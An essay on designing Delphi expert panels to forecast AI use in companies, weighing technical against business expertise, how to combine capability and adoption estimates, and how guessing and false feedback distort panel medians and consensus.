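# Choosing expert panels for Delphi forecasts about artificial intelligence: technical or business backgrounds

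## How a Delphi study works and why the choice of panel matters

In a Delphi study, a researcher forecasts by questioning a panel of experts anonymously in several rounds and giving them a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Researchers use this method when they have too little data for a statistical model. This is usually the case with new technology, and certainly with what artificial intelligence (AI) will do in companies, because there are few past observations to extrapolate from.

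Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four defining features of a Delphi study. The panellists (the people who answer the questionnaires) stay anonymous to each other, they answer more than once, the researcher controls what they learn of each other's views, and the result is a statistical average of the final answers. The design is meant to avoid the problems of committee meetings. A group knows more than any one of its members, but in a meeting people defer to whoever is senior or talks most, and they dislike backing down in front of colleagues. Anonymity lets panellists change their answers without embarrassment.

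### Origins

The Delphi method comes from the American research organisation RAND. Most accounts date it to the 1950s, though a later critical analysis by RAND put its beginnings in the late 1940s. According to *The Delphi Technique*, its first notable use was a US Air Force project in which experts considered bombing strategies from the viewpoint of Soviet planners.

Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an early and ambitious civilian Delphi study in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons, and asked them to look as far as fifty years ahead. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel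 answered each one. Some of the automation panel's items could go into a questionnaire today, such as the automation of office work and services to the point of displacing a quarter of the workforce, or the widespread use of automatic decision-making at management level, for which the panel's median answer was 1979.

### The procedure

The researcher begins by choosing the panel. In the classical version, the first questionnaire is open-ended, and panellists name the developments they think matter. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, then condensed the replies into 49 items. Most researchers now write the questions themselves, which is easier for everyone but limits the panel to answering what the researcher thought to ask.

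The next questionnaire asks for numbers. For each event, Gordon and Helmer's panellists assigned probabilities to a series of future periods, and the researchers used these to work out the year by which each panellist gave the event an even chance. A study of AI in companies might ask for such a year, or for the percentage of firms that will use a certain kind of system by 2030. The researcher then calculates the median and spread of the answers, collects the panellists' reasons, and sends everything back without names. The panellists read it and answer again, changing their estimates if they wish. Traditionally, only those with unusually high or low answers have to give reasons. Rowe and Wright would ask everybody, because two people can arrive at the same number for different reasons.

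The researcher repeats this cycle until a stopping rule applies. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, advise fixing the rule before the study starts. The rule can be based on elapsed time, the number of participants, agreement, or stability, meaning that answers have stopped changing between rounds. Rowe and Wright use stability and consider three rounds of structured questions generally enough. Answers can be stable without agreement. If half a panel settles on 20 per cent and the other half on 70, a study that uses a stability rule ends there. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to run more rounds to try to force a consensus on people who have good reasons to disagree.

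A real-time Delphi study has no rounds. Panellists log in to a website, see the current summary of answers as soon as they have given their own, and can revise theirs for as long as the study is open. Beiderbeck and colleagues ran one in the spring of 2020, with 110 experts, on what COVID-19 would do to European football. They closed it after eight weeks, although the panel had not reached consensus on every statement. The format is quick and makes it easy for people to join late, but the summary depends on who has answered so far. If engineers log in first, the managers who follow them see an average of the engineers' answers.

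### Median, interquartile range and consensus

Most Delphi studies report the median and the interquartile range for each question. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers. It runs from the lower quartile, which a quarter of the answers lie below, to the upper quartile, which a quarter lie above. In an invented example, nine panellists estimate what percentage of customer enquiries at large companies AI systems will settle without human help in 2030.

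| Round | Answers in order (per cent) | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 55, 60, 70, 90 | 40 | 25 to 60 (35 points) |
| Second | 20, 30, 35, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 90 | 40 | 35 to 50 (15 points) |

Consensus in a Delphi study usually means a narrow interquartile range, and the researcher decides what counts as narrow. Beiderbeck and colleagues accept a range of at most a quarter of the scale, which is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By that standard, the nine panellists reach consensus only in the second round, although the median has not changed. The panellist who said 90 has not changed their estimate either. That estimate has no influence on the interquartile range, but this panellist may be the only one of the nine to have run such a system.

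A narrow range shows that panellists agree, which is not to say that they are right. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Between the third questionnaire and the fourth the median went from 1995 to 1990, and the interquartile range shrank from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. No machine could do this in 2000. (Gordon and Helmer had also clarified the wording in between, which may account for some of the shrinkage.)

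### How accurate Delphi studies are

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of answers from people who never saw each other's answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. The first count is weaker evidence than it appears, because only five of the twelve studies reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds. The other seven gave more qualified support, and in one of them accuracy rose for panels of experts but not for panels of non-experts. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

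The experiments also differ from real forecasting. Researchers mostly used students, often simplified the procedure, and in some cases asked for facts from an almanac. Rowe and Wright suspect that this makes Delphi look worse than it is, since students who know nothing about a subject can't learn about it from each other. There is almost no evidence on forecasts over decades. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend the method to AI developers for estimating risks, but they found only one study of its long-term accuracy. It covered thirty years of the mental health profession in the United States, and the panellists were right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one panel in one profession. Koessler and Schuett add that accuracy may depend largely on how much detail panellists exchange between rounds,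 how skilled they are at forecasting, and how well they know the subject.

### Why the panel decides the result

Delphi researchers cannot calculate the likely sampling error as pollsters can, because nobody keeps a register of experts on AI in companies from which to draw a random sample. Beiderbeck and colleagues say the aim is to get the highest level of expertise on the panel, not to represent a population. The interquartile range therefore describes the spread of answers among these particular panelists and is not a margin of error. A researcher with different contacts might recruit a different panel and get a different median. About half of Gordon and Helmer's respondents, for example, worked for RAND or advised it. Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend recruiting through personal contacts because it is faster, but warn that people from one network may think alike.

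Panels are also small. Rowe and Wright recommend five to twenty people, and the few experiments on size, with panels of three to eleven, found no clear difference in accuracy. But in a small panel, replacing a couple of members can shift the result. Suppose that in the invented example the five lowest first-round answers came from business people and the four highest from engineers. If the researcher had invited two more engineers, who answered 60 and 70, in place of the two business people with the lowest answers, the median would have been 60 instead of 40 without anyone changing their mind.

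The word "expert" has no agreed definition. Beiderbeck and colleagues mention age, years of work, occupation, academic degree and number of publications as possible criteria, and leave the choice to the researcher. A doctoral student in machine learning and a manager with thirty years in retail banking can each count as an expert or not, depending on the criteria chosen. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) called the method's definition and sampling of experts unsystematic and impossible to replicate. It also reported considerable evidence that the answers of experts and laymen were indistinguishable in most cases.

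If Sackman's finding held for AI, the choice of panel would hardly matter. But another possible explanation is that the people researchers called experts knew little about the particular questions and so answered like laymen. Gordon and Helmer noticed a similar problem in their own panels. Each panel's questions covered a wide field, no panellist was equally competent in all of it, and they concluded that less well-informed estimates had "somewhat diluted" those of better-informed panellists. Counting answers from volunteers who belonged to other panels made the problem slightly worse. Even knowledge of the subject has limits, since Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are more useful for judging the present than for predicting change.

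### Technical and business backgrounds

Candidates for a panel forecasting AI in companies come from two backgrounds. Technical experts build, train, test or research AI systems, such as a machine-learning engineer, a research scientist at an AI company, a computer science professor who works on language models, or a tester at a government institute. Business experts manage, advise or study organisations, or run the work that AI might do, such as a chief operating officer, a management consultant, a professor of organisation studies, or the head of a call centre or an insurer's claims department. The business definition has to be wide because a call-centre manager who has never read a paper on AI still knows which calls go wrong and what those calls cost.

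Both definitions depend on what people do, because job titles are poor guides. A data scientist at a bank counts as technical if the models they build and test are AI models, but these may be credit-scoring models that have little in common with the systems in the questionnaire. The same person may have attended enough risk committee meetings to know better than most researchers why a bank doesn't use a model that works. Technology consultants mostly count as business experts, since their job is to advise clients on what to buy and how to reorganise around it, but a consultant who writes and tests the software is a technical expert.

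Heads of AI companies are the hardest to classify as technical or business experts. Many began as researchers, and they see models before the public does. But they spend their days managing, they know other companies largely as customers, and they have a financial interest in a high forecast. The researcher running the study can defend either label if they write down the rule before sending invitations and apply it to everyone in the same position. Some people in these hard-to-classify groups will be experts in both fields, meaning that they meet one stated standard for technical knowledge and another for business knowledge, but a job title alone does not show this.

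Forecasting how companies will use AI requires both technical and business knowledge, because a capability has to exist before companies can adopt it, and even then they often fail to. For example, the share of insurers that will let AI systems settle ordinary claims by 2030 depends partly on how reliably the systems will read a claims file by then, which is a question for technical experts. It depends just as much on what insurers' lawyers, regulators, budgets and old software will allow, which business experts know better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, where much of the apparent disagreement arises because some forecasters have technical capability in mind and others deployment or the transformation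 of society. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so whoever sets up the panel has to decide which gap to accept, or how to fill it.

*Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), an early Delphi forecast of data processing, started from what users intended to do and when, "independent of technological constraints". A panel can answer such questions from its knowledge of the work, and can list the capabilities that users will want. However, this kind of forecast cannot establish whether engineers will be able to supply those capabilities by the date in question.

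## Working out what each question requires the panel to know

Before looking for panellists, the researcher should split the forecast into smaller questions, because a single question about AI in companies often contains several that require different knowledge. An example is "Will AI do half of financial controllers' work in large firms by 2030?" (A financial controller manages a company's accounts, budgets and internal financial reports.) Panellists have to judge whether AI systems will be able to do the work, whether they will do it cheaply and reliably enough, and whether firms will then hand it over. What happens to the controllers afterwards is a separate question.

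### Splitting a forecast into parts

| Part | Question about financial controllers | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will AI systems be able to close the monthly accounts and explain departures from the budget? | Technical experts, if they have a description of the work |
| Cost and reliability | How often will the systems make mistakes, and what will they cost to run and check? | Technical experts for the forecast, business experts for what firms can tolerate |
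| Adoption | If such systems are on sale, how much of the work will large firms give them? | Business experts |
| Consequences | Will firms employ fewer controllers or give them other work? | Business experts, including economists who study firms |

Questions about cost and reliability require both technical and business knowledge. An engineer may be able to forecast that a system will book one invoice in five hundred to the wrong account. A controller knows whether the auditors would accept that error rate and how long it would take to find the errors. It makes sense to ask business experts for the acceptable error rate and price first, then ask technical experts when systems will meet them. Otherwise the technical experts have to make up their own standards, which may differ.

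Forecasters from different professions tend to answer different parts of a question. According to Sarma and colleagues, computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists forecast when it will change the economy. If a computer scientist predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045, both may be right. The gap between the two is hard to estimate from history. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Electricity is probably the better comparison for the controller question, because reorganising a finance department requires much more of a firm than opening a chatbot account.

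Published questionnaires don't always separate capability from adoption. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Marketing Management*, a master's thesis based on a real-time Delphi study, has 17 statements that panellists rated from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree). One, about capability, is that within five years AI systems will predict sales considerably more accurately than current ones. Another, about adoption, is that market segmentation systems based on machine learning will be dominant in medium and large enterprises. A third combines the two: most companies with an online presence will use AI systems "capable of recognizing the customer in a more efficient way". A panellist who rates this statement 2 may doubt that the systems will be capable of this or that most companies will use them, and the researcher can tell which only if the written comment explains it.

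The same thesis contains some evidence on who knows about adoption. In preliminary interviews in 2019, four people with knowledge of marketing, AI and data science said that general managers and marketing directors decide whether to adopt AI, while IT departments advise but never decide. The main obstacles they named were the perceived value of the investment and a lack of people inside the company who could follow the project. Four interviews, mostly about Portugal, are weak evidence. But Seppälä, Liu and Khajavi, in *Thematic notes on "How AI Agents May Reshape Operations Management"*, report a similar view from an interview for a newer Delphi study, that the development of AI agents will depend on technical capability and also on organisational design, regulation and contracts. A machine-learning engineer has no particular reason to know about those last three.

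Some questions need very little technical knowledge. In *Algorithmic management in the context of organizational leadership and expert work*, Tuomi and Vuori asked a Finnish panel about the leadership of knowledge-intensive organisations in 2035. One statement concerned giving AI a vote in executive teams or on boards. The panellists disagreed widely, and their median probability rating was 0 on a scale from −3 to +3. They came from top and middle management, research, consulting, the public sector, and employer and employee organisations. That mix suits the question, because whether AI gets a vote depends more on company law and accountability for decisions than on how good the AI is.

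*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reports a Delphi study on which questions and methods researchers should prioritise when they forecast AI. The study was about forecasting itself, so neither engineers nor managers were the obvious choice for the panel. The organisers mainly wanted people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 of the 32 they invited took part.

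This way of choosing a panel conflicts with the common idea that all contributors' ideas have equal value in a Delphi study. Ipsos, a research company that ran a Delphi study for the UK government on how AI adoption will affect the skills people need, gives this as a principle of the method. The principle is reasonable for collecting ideas, since anyone can make a useful suggestion about training, but it doesn't justify giving everyone's numerical estimates equal weight. Gordon and Helmer complained that estimates were diluted by panellists who answered questions outside their own competence.

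### The argument for technical knowledge

The argument for putting capability questions to technical experts can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion.

1. To forecast whether AI will be able to do a task by a given date, a panellist must know what current systems do, why they fail at the rest, and what researchers are trying in order to fix the failures.
2. People get this knowledge mainly by building, testing or researching AI systems.
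3. Panellists without it can only guess, and their guesses can distort the panel's result.
4. Therefore technical experts should answer the capability questions.

To judge the first premise, panellists need to know why current systems fail as well as how often. Suppose a system correctly reconciles 90 per cent of a company's accounts. It may fail on the remaining 10 per cent because it misreads scanned invoices, or because somebody knows the explanation for a payment but nobody has written it down. Better image recognition would solve the first problem but not the second. A panellist who knows only the 90 per cent figure can extend a trend line, but cannot tell whether the trend will continue.

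The best support for the second premise comes from Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected expert judgements of AI. They say that information about current capabilities is scattered, highly technical and quickly out of date, so only people with a high level of expertise can follow it. Projections generally rest on ongoing research grants, which again favours people who do research. However, they are explaining why they needed very good computer scientists, and do not compare them with managers. The premise is also weaker now that anyone can try a leading model on their own work. A controller who has used one for a year may know of failures that its developers have never seen, but is still unlikely to know what the developers are doing about them.

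The nearest precedent for a technical panel on a management question is Noponen's interview study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Management* (2019). Noponen asked six people how much of managers' work AI could replace within ten years, and made knowledge of AI the requirement for taking part. The six were a research director, a research professor, a data scientist, a software architect and two consultants. On average they thought AI could automate a third of the tasks of operational and middle managers, and slightly less than a quarter of those of senior managers. Noponen does not explain the requirement, so the study is a precedent for using a technical panel but offers no argument for doing so.

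Noponen's interviews also illustrate the main objection, that a technical expert may not know what the job consists of. The data scientist gave the example of a factory manager who spends a lot of time adjusting duty schedules, and added that how far AI can replace a manager depends on how much of their work is like that. So an estimate of "a third of the tasks" depends on how managers spend their working weeks, which Noponen did not require anyone to know. The OECD project had the same difficulty, and Baret and colleagues say it needed organisational and industrial psychologists to clarify what a task involves for the person doing it.

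I think the objection is right about the job but does not overturn the conclusion. Business experts can describe the work, and technical experts can then judge the items in that description. *A profession in transition* describes a study of accounting that followed roughly this order. A Delphi study identified future roles and tasks, and expert workshops then clarified the tasks and considered whether people or AI would do them.

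Another objection is that knowing a field does not make someone good at predicting it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers they surveyed "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI. This is a reason to treat technical knowledge as necessary but not sufficient, and to look at how accurate each group has been. But most managers are not trained forecasters either, so the objection does not justify giving them the capability questions.

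The argument also doesn't establish how many panellists need technical knowledge. In a Delphi study, one well-informed panellist can explain to the others why a certain kind of failure will persist, provided that the researcher passes on the explanation and the others can follow it. The premises therefore support having technical knowledge on the panel, but they support an all-technical panel only if the explanations shared between rounds lack the detail the other panellists need.

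### Computer scientists and human tests at the OECD

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project shows what can go wrong even when every rater has a technical background. The project aimed to compare AI with human skills to inform education and employment policy. In a 2016 pilot study, computer scientists met for two days to go through the 113 questions of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy, among other things. They answered Yes, No or Maybe when asked whether AI could solve each question, assuming that a development team had one year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques. They also made projections for later years, but mainly assessed the technology of the time.

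The project used a modified Delphi method for most of its later studies, in 2021 and 2022. A core group of 10 to 15 experts had already worked on the pilot and its follow-up. Experts rated the questions in an online survey, received a summary of the group's ratings and discussed them in a three-hour online meeting. The organisers then invited them to change their ratings, but nobody did. Baret and colleagues think the meeting had already served this purpose, because experts often said during it how they would change their judgements. The surveys were also long. The ratings all came from a single round, and the organisers had to infer the experts' revised views from the discussion.

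The experts never reached overall consensus in their ratings. Agreement rose between the pilot and the follow-ups on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low. In discussion, however, the experts largely agreed about what AI could do with the numeracy questions on which their ratings differed.

The panelists disagreed partly because they understood the task differently. Some judged whether a system could answer this particular set of questions, while others treated the questions as a sample of a broad ability the system would need. Some also thought the million-dollar budget was unrealistic for commercial development. These disagreements did not come from differences in knowledge of AI, and a panel of managers could have had them too.

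The other reason, which is more relevant to choosing a panel, is that computer scientists know different parts of computer science. A specialist in language might not know of recent advances in computer vision, and so might underrate AI on a question that includes a picture. Experts tended to rely on the benchmark results they happened to know, out of thousands. "Technical expert" is therefore too broad a category for some capability questions. For the controller's invoices, someone who works on document processing is a better choice than someone who works on robots, even if the roboticist has more impressive publications.

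To address the misunderstandings, the project gave experts a description of what a later science test measured and ten example questions, and required them to outline one AI system that would take the whole test. Outside advisers also favoured asking experts how confident they were that the system could do a task, and allowing "Don't know" as an answer. Baret and colleagues report that the experts understood their task better after these changes, but still not well enough to agree in their ratings.

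The larger change was to rely less on expert judgement. The experts kept citing benchmark tests, competitions and formal evaluations to justify their ratings, so the project began to use those results directly. Experts now help to select and interpret the results, and their own judgements remain relevant where no direct measure exists. A Delphi researcher can do much the same by looking up what AI systems can do today, sending the evidence to all panellists, and keeping the panel's time for forecasting. The OECD's raters were computer scientists, so its experience does not show whether managers would have judged capability better or worse. Even if the raters had agreed with each other, they could still have been wrong.

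### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The survey by Grace and colleagues is the best-known example of a large gap between two forecasts from the same profession. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The result was a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date was 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

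Grace and colleagues put the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, so as worded, both are about capability. They are also nearly the same question, since an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 69-year gap between the two estimates to the time firms need to adopt the technology, writing that the second estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction, but the answers do not show how many did.

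Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. It may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same thing is worded differently. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all labour, respondents had to consider when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to choose a later date for all jobs. The two questions went to different groups, of 1,714 and 774 people, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

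The form of the answer also mattered. Some respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years for each, while others received fixed years and estimated the probabilities. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. So even with the right panel, the wording of a capability question can shift the result by more than a decade. For a panel on financial controllers, it would be unwise to ask about "tasks" in one round and "jobs" in the next.

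"Feasible" also needs a definition. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if the laboratory would choose not to. The OECD used the same time limit but capped the budget at a million dollars. A task could easily meet one definition and not the other, and meeting either doesn't show that a company could buy the system.

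The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the forecast date for all tasks came forward by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. They also cited a newer series, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025 and covers capabilities, adoption and impact. Its median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by that year, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

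### Combining the answers about financial controllers

The researcher then has to combine the separate answers on capability and adoption. Suppose that technical experts and business experts have both answered both parts of the controller question. "Capability" means that by 2030 AI systems can do half of the work at an agreed cost and error rate. "Adoption" means that, if the systems can do that half, large firms have given it to them by the same date. The numbers in this example are invented.

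| Source of the answers | Capability | Adoption, given capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Business experts | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Each part from those who know it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Average of the first two results | – | – | 0.42 |

The technical experts think the event is likely, and the business experts think it is very unlikely. Multiplying the technical experts' probability for capability by the business experts' probability for adoption gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The rationale for this forecast is that the systems will probably be good enough, but most large firms will probably not have handed over that much of the work by 2030.

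The average of the two totals is 0.42, which neither group's reasoning produces. Someone who had no idea which group was right about the whole question could defend this average, but it gives the technical experts most of the influence over the adoption estimate, which the business experts know more about. If we give each group's complete view a weight of one half, the chance of capability is 0.55. The chance of adoption given capability must then be 0.42 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.76, which is much closer to the technical experts' 0.9 than to the business experts' 0.4. The technical experts' adoption estimate counts for more because they are more confident that there will be something to adopt.

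Multiplying is correct only if the adoption answer is conditional on the capability. Business experts who are asked "Will large firms give half of this work to AI by 2030?" will include their own doubts about the technology, and in this example would answer 0.12. Multiplying that by the technical experts' 0.8 gives about 0.10, which counts doubts about the technology twice. The question has to be worded something like "Suppose that AI systems can do the tasks on this list, at this price and error rate. What is the chance that large firms will have given them half of the work by the end of 2030?" Panellists must be willing to accept the supposition even if they think it far-fetched.

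Both groups must also have the same capability in mind. If the technical experts' 0.8 refers to a laboratory demonstration and the business experts' 0.4 to a product that an auditor would accept, multiplying the two numbers gives a meaningless result. "Half of the work" must also be defined, for instance as half of the hours that controllers in large firms now spend on a given list of tasks. The calculation assumes that firms cannot have AI do the work before AI is able to do it. That assumption is safe here, but it would not be if the question were about how many firms will buy such systems, because firms sometimes buy software that turns out not to work.

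The forecast also depends on when the capability arrives, which is easier to overlook. Firms have three years to adopt a capability that arrives in 2027, but almost no time if it arrives in late 2030. Suppose the technical experts' 0.8 consists of a 0.4 chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 0.4 chance of arrival between 2028 and 2030. The business experts put adoption by 2030 at 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The forecast is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, as before. But if the technical experts put the whole 0.8 in the later period, the forecast would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Business experts therefore need a question that gives an arrival date. If the researcher can ask them only one version, it should use the date that the technical experts consider most likely.

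The researcher should read the business experts' reasons for their 0.3 for capability before discarding it. These experts may be underestimating the technology, but they may also know that controllers spend much of the month getting department heads to explain odd figures, and that the technical experts were thinking of spreadsheets. In that case, the technical experts' 0.8 applies to a different job, and they should see a corrected list of tasks before the researcher multiplies any estimates.

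## What guessing does to a panel's result

People who argue for putting capability questions to technical experts assume that other panellists would guess, and that their guesses would distort the result. A guess here is an answer given without relevant knowledge, whether or not the panellist realises it. There is good evidence that people guess. How much this distorts the result depends on how many panellists guess, whether their guesses err in the same direction, and what they do once they see the other answers.

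### Why people answer questions they know little about

The simplest reason people guess is that they feel expected to answer. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but about a third of them gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Delphi panelists have more reason to answer, because the researcher chose them as experts and may be paying them. A finance director who leaves half the technical questions blank may also feel they are letting the researcher down.

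Panellists may also sincerely believe that they know the answer. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance in general and about particular financial terms, some of which did not exist. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, a hundred people rated 15 terms, three of them invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). In another experiment, the researchers warned 49 people that some terms would be fictitious. The self-proclaimed experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with the fakes, so they were probably not just trying to look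 good.

A further experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes such claims. Some participants took an easy quiz about famous American cities, some took a hard one about obscure places, and the rest took none. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography more highly and were more likely to say they knew invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon. An invitation to join an expert panel might have the same effect as the easy quiz, though the experiment did not test this.

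In later work by the same researchers, people claimed more knowledge of nonexistent concepts when these appeared among familiar ones, according to a summary from the journal OBHDP (2025). A questionnaire that asks a manager about budgets, staffing and suppliers, and then about the reliability of AI agents, mixes familiar and unfamiliar topics in the same way. A little teaching may also increase such claims. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* describes two semester-long studies that compared students' claims to know fictitious terms before and after an introductory course, with students in other courses as a control. A manager who has just taken a two-day course on AI may overclaim in a similar way.

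These experiments show that relying on panellists to judge whether they know enough to answer does little to prevent guessing. However, none of the experiments asked for forecasts, and recognising a made-up term is a different task from estimating a date.

### How guesses affect the median and the interquartile range

Suppose a researcher asks in what year AI systems will be able to close a large company's monthly accounts without help. Ten panellists know something about this, and answer 2028, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2030, 2031 and 2032. Five others guess. (All the numbers are invented.)

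If the guesses have nothing in common, they might be 2027, 2027, 2035, 2040 and 2050. These guesses widen the interquartile range from one year to four, but hardly affect the median, because some fall on each side of it. But if all five guessers have read the same news stories about AI failing at simple arithmetic, they might instead answer 2038, 2040, 2040, 2040 and 2045.

| Panel | Median | Interquartile range |
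|---|---|---|
| Ten informed panellists alone | 2029.5 | 2029 to 2030 |
| With five scattered guesses | 2030 | 2028 to 2032 |
| With five late guesses | 2030 | 2029 to 2040 |
| With five late guessers who then adopt the median | 2030 | 2029 to 2030 |

Even the late guesses barely move the median, because a guess of 2045 shifts it no more than a guess of 2033 would. The mean would have risen from 2029.6 to 2033.3. Once more than a quarter of the answers are late guesses, they set the upper end of the interquartile range, which is now 2040.

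The researcher then reports the median and the range to the panel. The five guessers see that their dates are about ten years later than the median, have no particular reason to defend them, and change them to 2030. The range shrinks from eleven years to one. By almost any rule the panel has reached consensus, yet no informed panelist has changed an answer. A stopping rule based on stability would only delay this conclusion. Because a third of the answers changed between the two rounds, the study would go to a third round, in which nobody would have a reason to change an answer.

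In this case the published date does no harm, because it is nearly the date the informed panellists gave at the start. But the claim that fifteen experts converged on it after considering each other's views is misleading, because ten agreed from the start and the other five copied them. Readers of the final report could not tell this from the range alone, because ranges normally narrow in Delphi studies. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that answers drew markedly closer together from round to round in most of RAND's experiments. Written reasons would help readers tell guesses from considered forecasts, but Rowe and Wright note that researchers often ask for just a single number, such as the year by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

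The median no longer protects the panel's result once most of the panelists are guessing. The next table keeps the ten informed answers and adds more late guesses, the earliest of which is always 2038.

| Late guesses added to ten informed answers | Median |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2030 |
| 7 | 2031 |
| 9 | 2032 |
| 10 | 2035 |
| 11 | 2038 |
| 20, in the same proportions as the first five | 2040 |

With up to nine guesses, the median stays within the range of the informed answers but moves towards the latest of them. With ten, it falls halfway between 2032 and 2038, at 2035, which nobody chose. With eleven or more, it depends only on the guesses. The informed panellists then receive the summary as the panel's view, and if the researcher asks only people with unusual answers to justify them, some of those people will be among the panel's most knowledgeable.

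Guessers could plausibly make up the majority of a panel. If a panel is split equally between technical and business experts, and none of the business experts know the answer, one technical expert who works on something unrelated is enough to create that majority. The OECD's computer scientists, for example, did not all keep up with one another's specialisms.

It is harder to establish how often guesses share a source. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, cites a study by Albertson and Cutler in which different groups of panellists held different views of the world, and these views correlated with how far ahead they placed events. One would expect this if people fill gaps in their knowledge from a general picture of the future. OBrien also describes a Delphi study by Bedford on communications services in the home, which found remarkably few differences between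 26 experts and 25 housewives. OBrien counts this as evidence that experts add little, but both groups may have drawn on the same popular ideas about the future, or the housewives may have known things about homes that made up for what they did not know about communications. The agreement does not show which explanation is right.

### Experiments with false feedback

The fifteen-answer example assumes that guessers move to the median. Several researchers have tested whether panellists follow the summary by giving them a false one. Cyphert and Gant (1971) reported an item as highly rated when their panel had rated it below average, and the panel then rated it above average. OBrien cites three such studies, in which the average second-round answer moved towards the false result, and concludes that a Delphi study can guide opinion as well as collect it.

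Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a similar experiment in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). A class of 21 transport planners rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport link. The researchers then falsified the first-round results for one goal, low construction and operating costs, to make the group's rating of it look much lower than it was. They chose this goal because the participants largely agreed on it and would probably be surprised by the false result.

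In the second round, some participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. The distribution of ratings changed by 38 per cent on the researchers' measure, so at least eight of the 21 participants must have changed their rating. This was the largest change for any goal, although ratings for some other goals shifted by about a quarter after genuine feedback. The participants then saw the real second-round results, which were closer to their original views than the false ones. Most of the effect disappeared in the third round, but a slight shift towards the false result remained until the end.

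This result covers one goal in one class, and there is no correct answer to how important costs are. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) used questions with correct answers. Participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes and received false group results. They had more than enough expertise to give reasonable answers unaided, but most tended to move towards the false result. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and the participants' confidence mostly rose too.

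Only the guessers move in the fifteen-answer example, but Tolon's result suggests that people who know the subject may also follow the panel. A majority of guessers could therefore do more harm than the second table shows, and a researcher can't identify the guessers afterwards by looking for people who changed their answers. Confidence isn't a reliable sign either. Scheibe and colleagues found no significant connection between the number of answers participants felt highly confident about and how far they moved.

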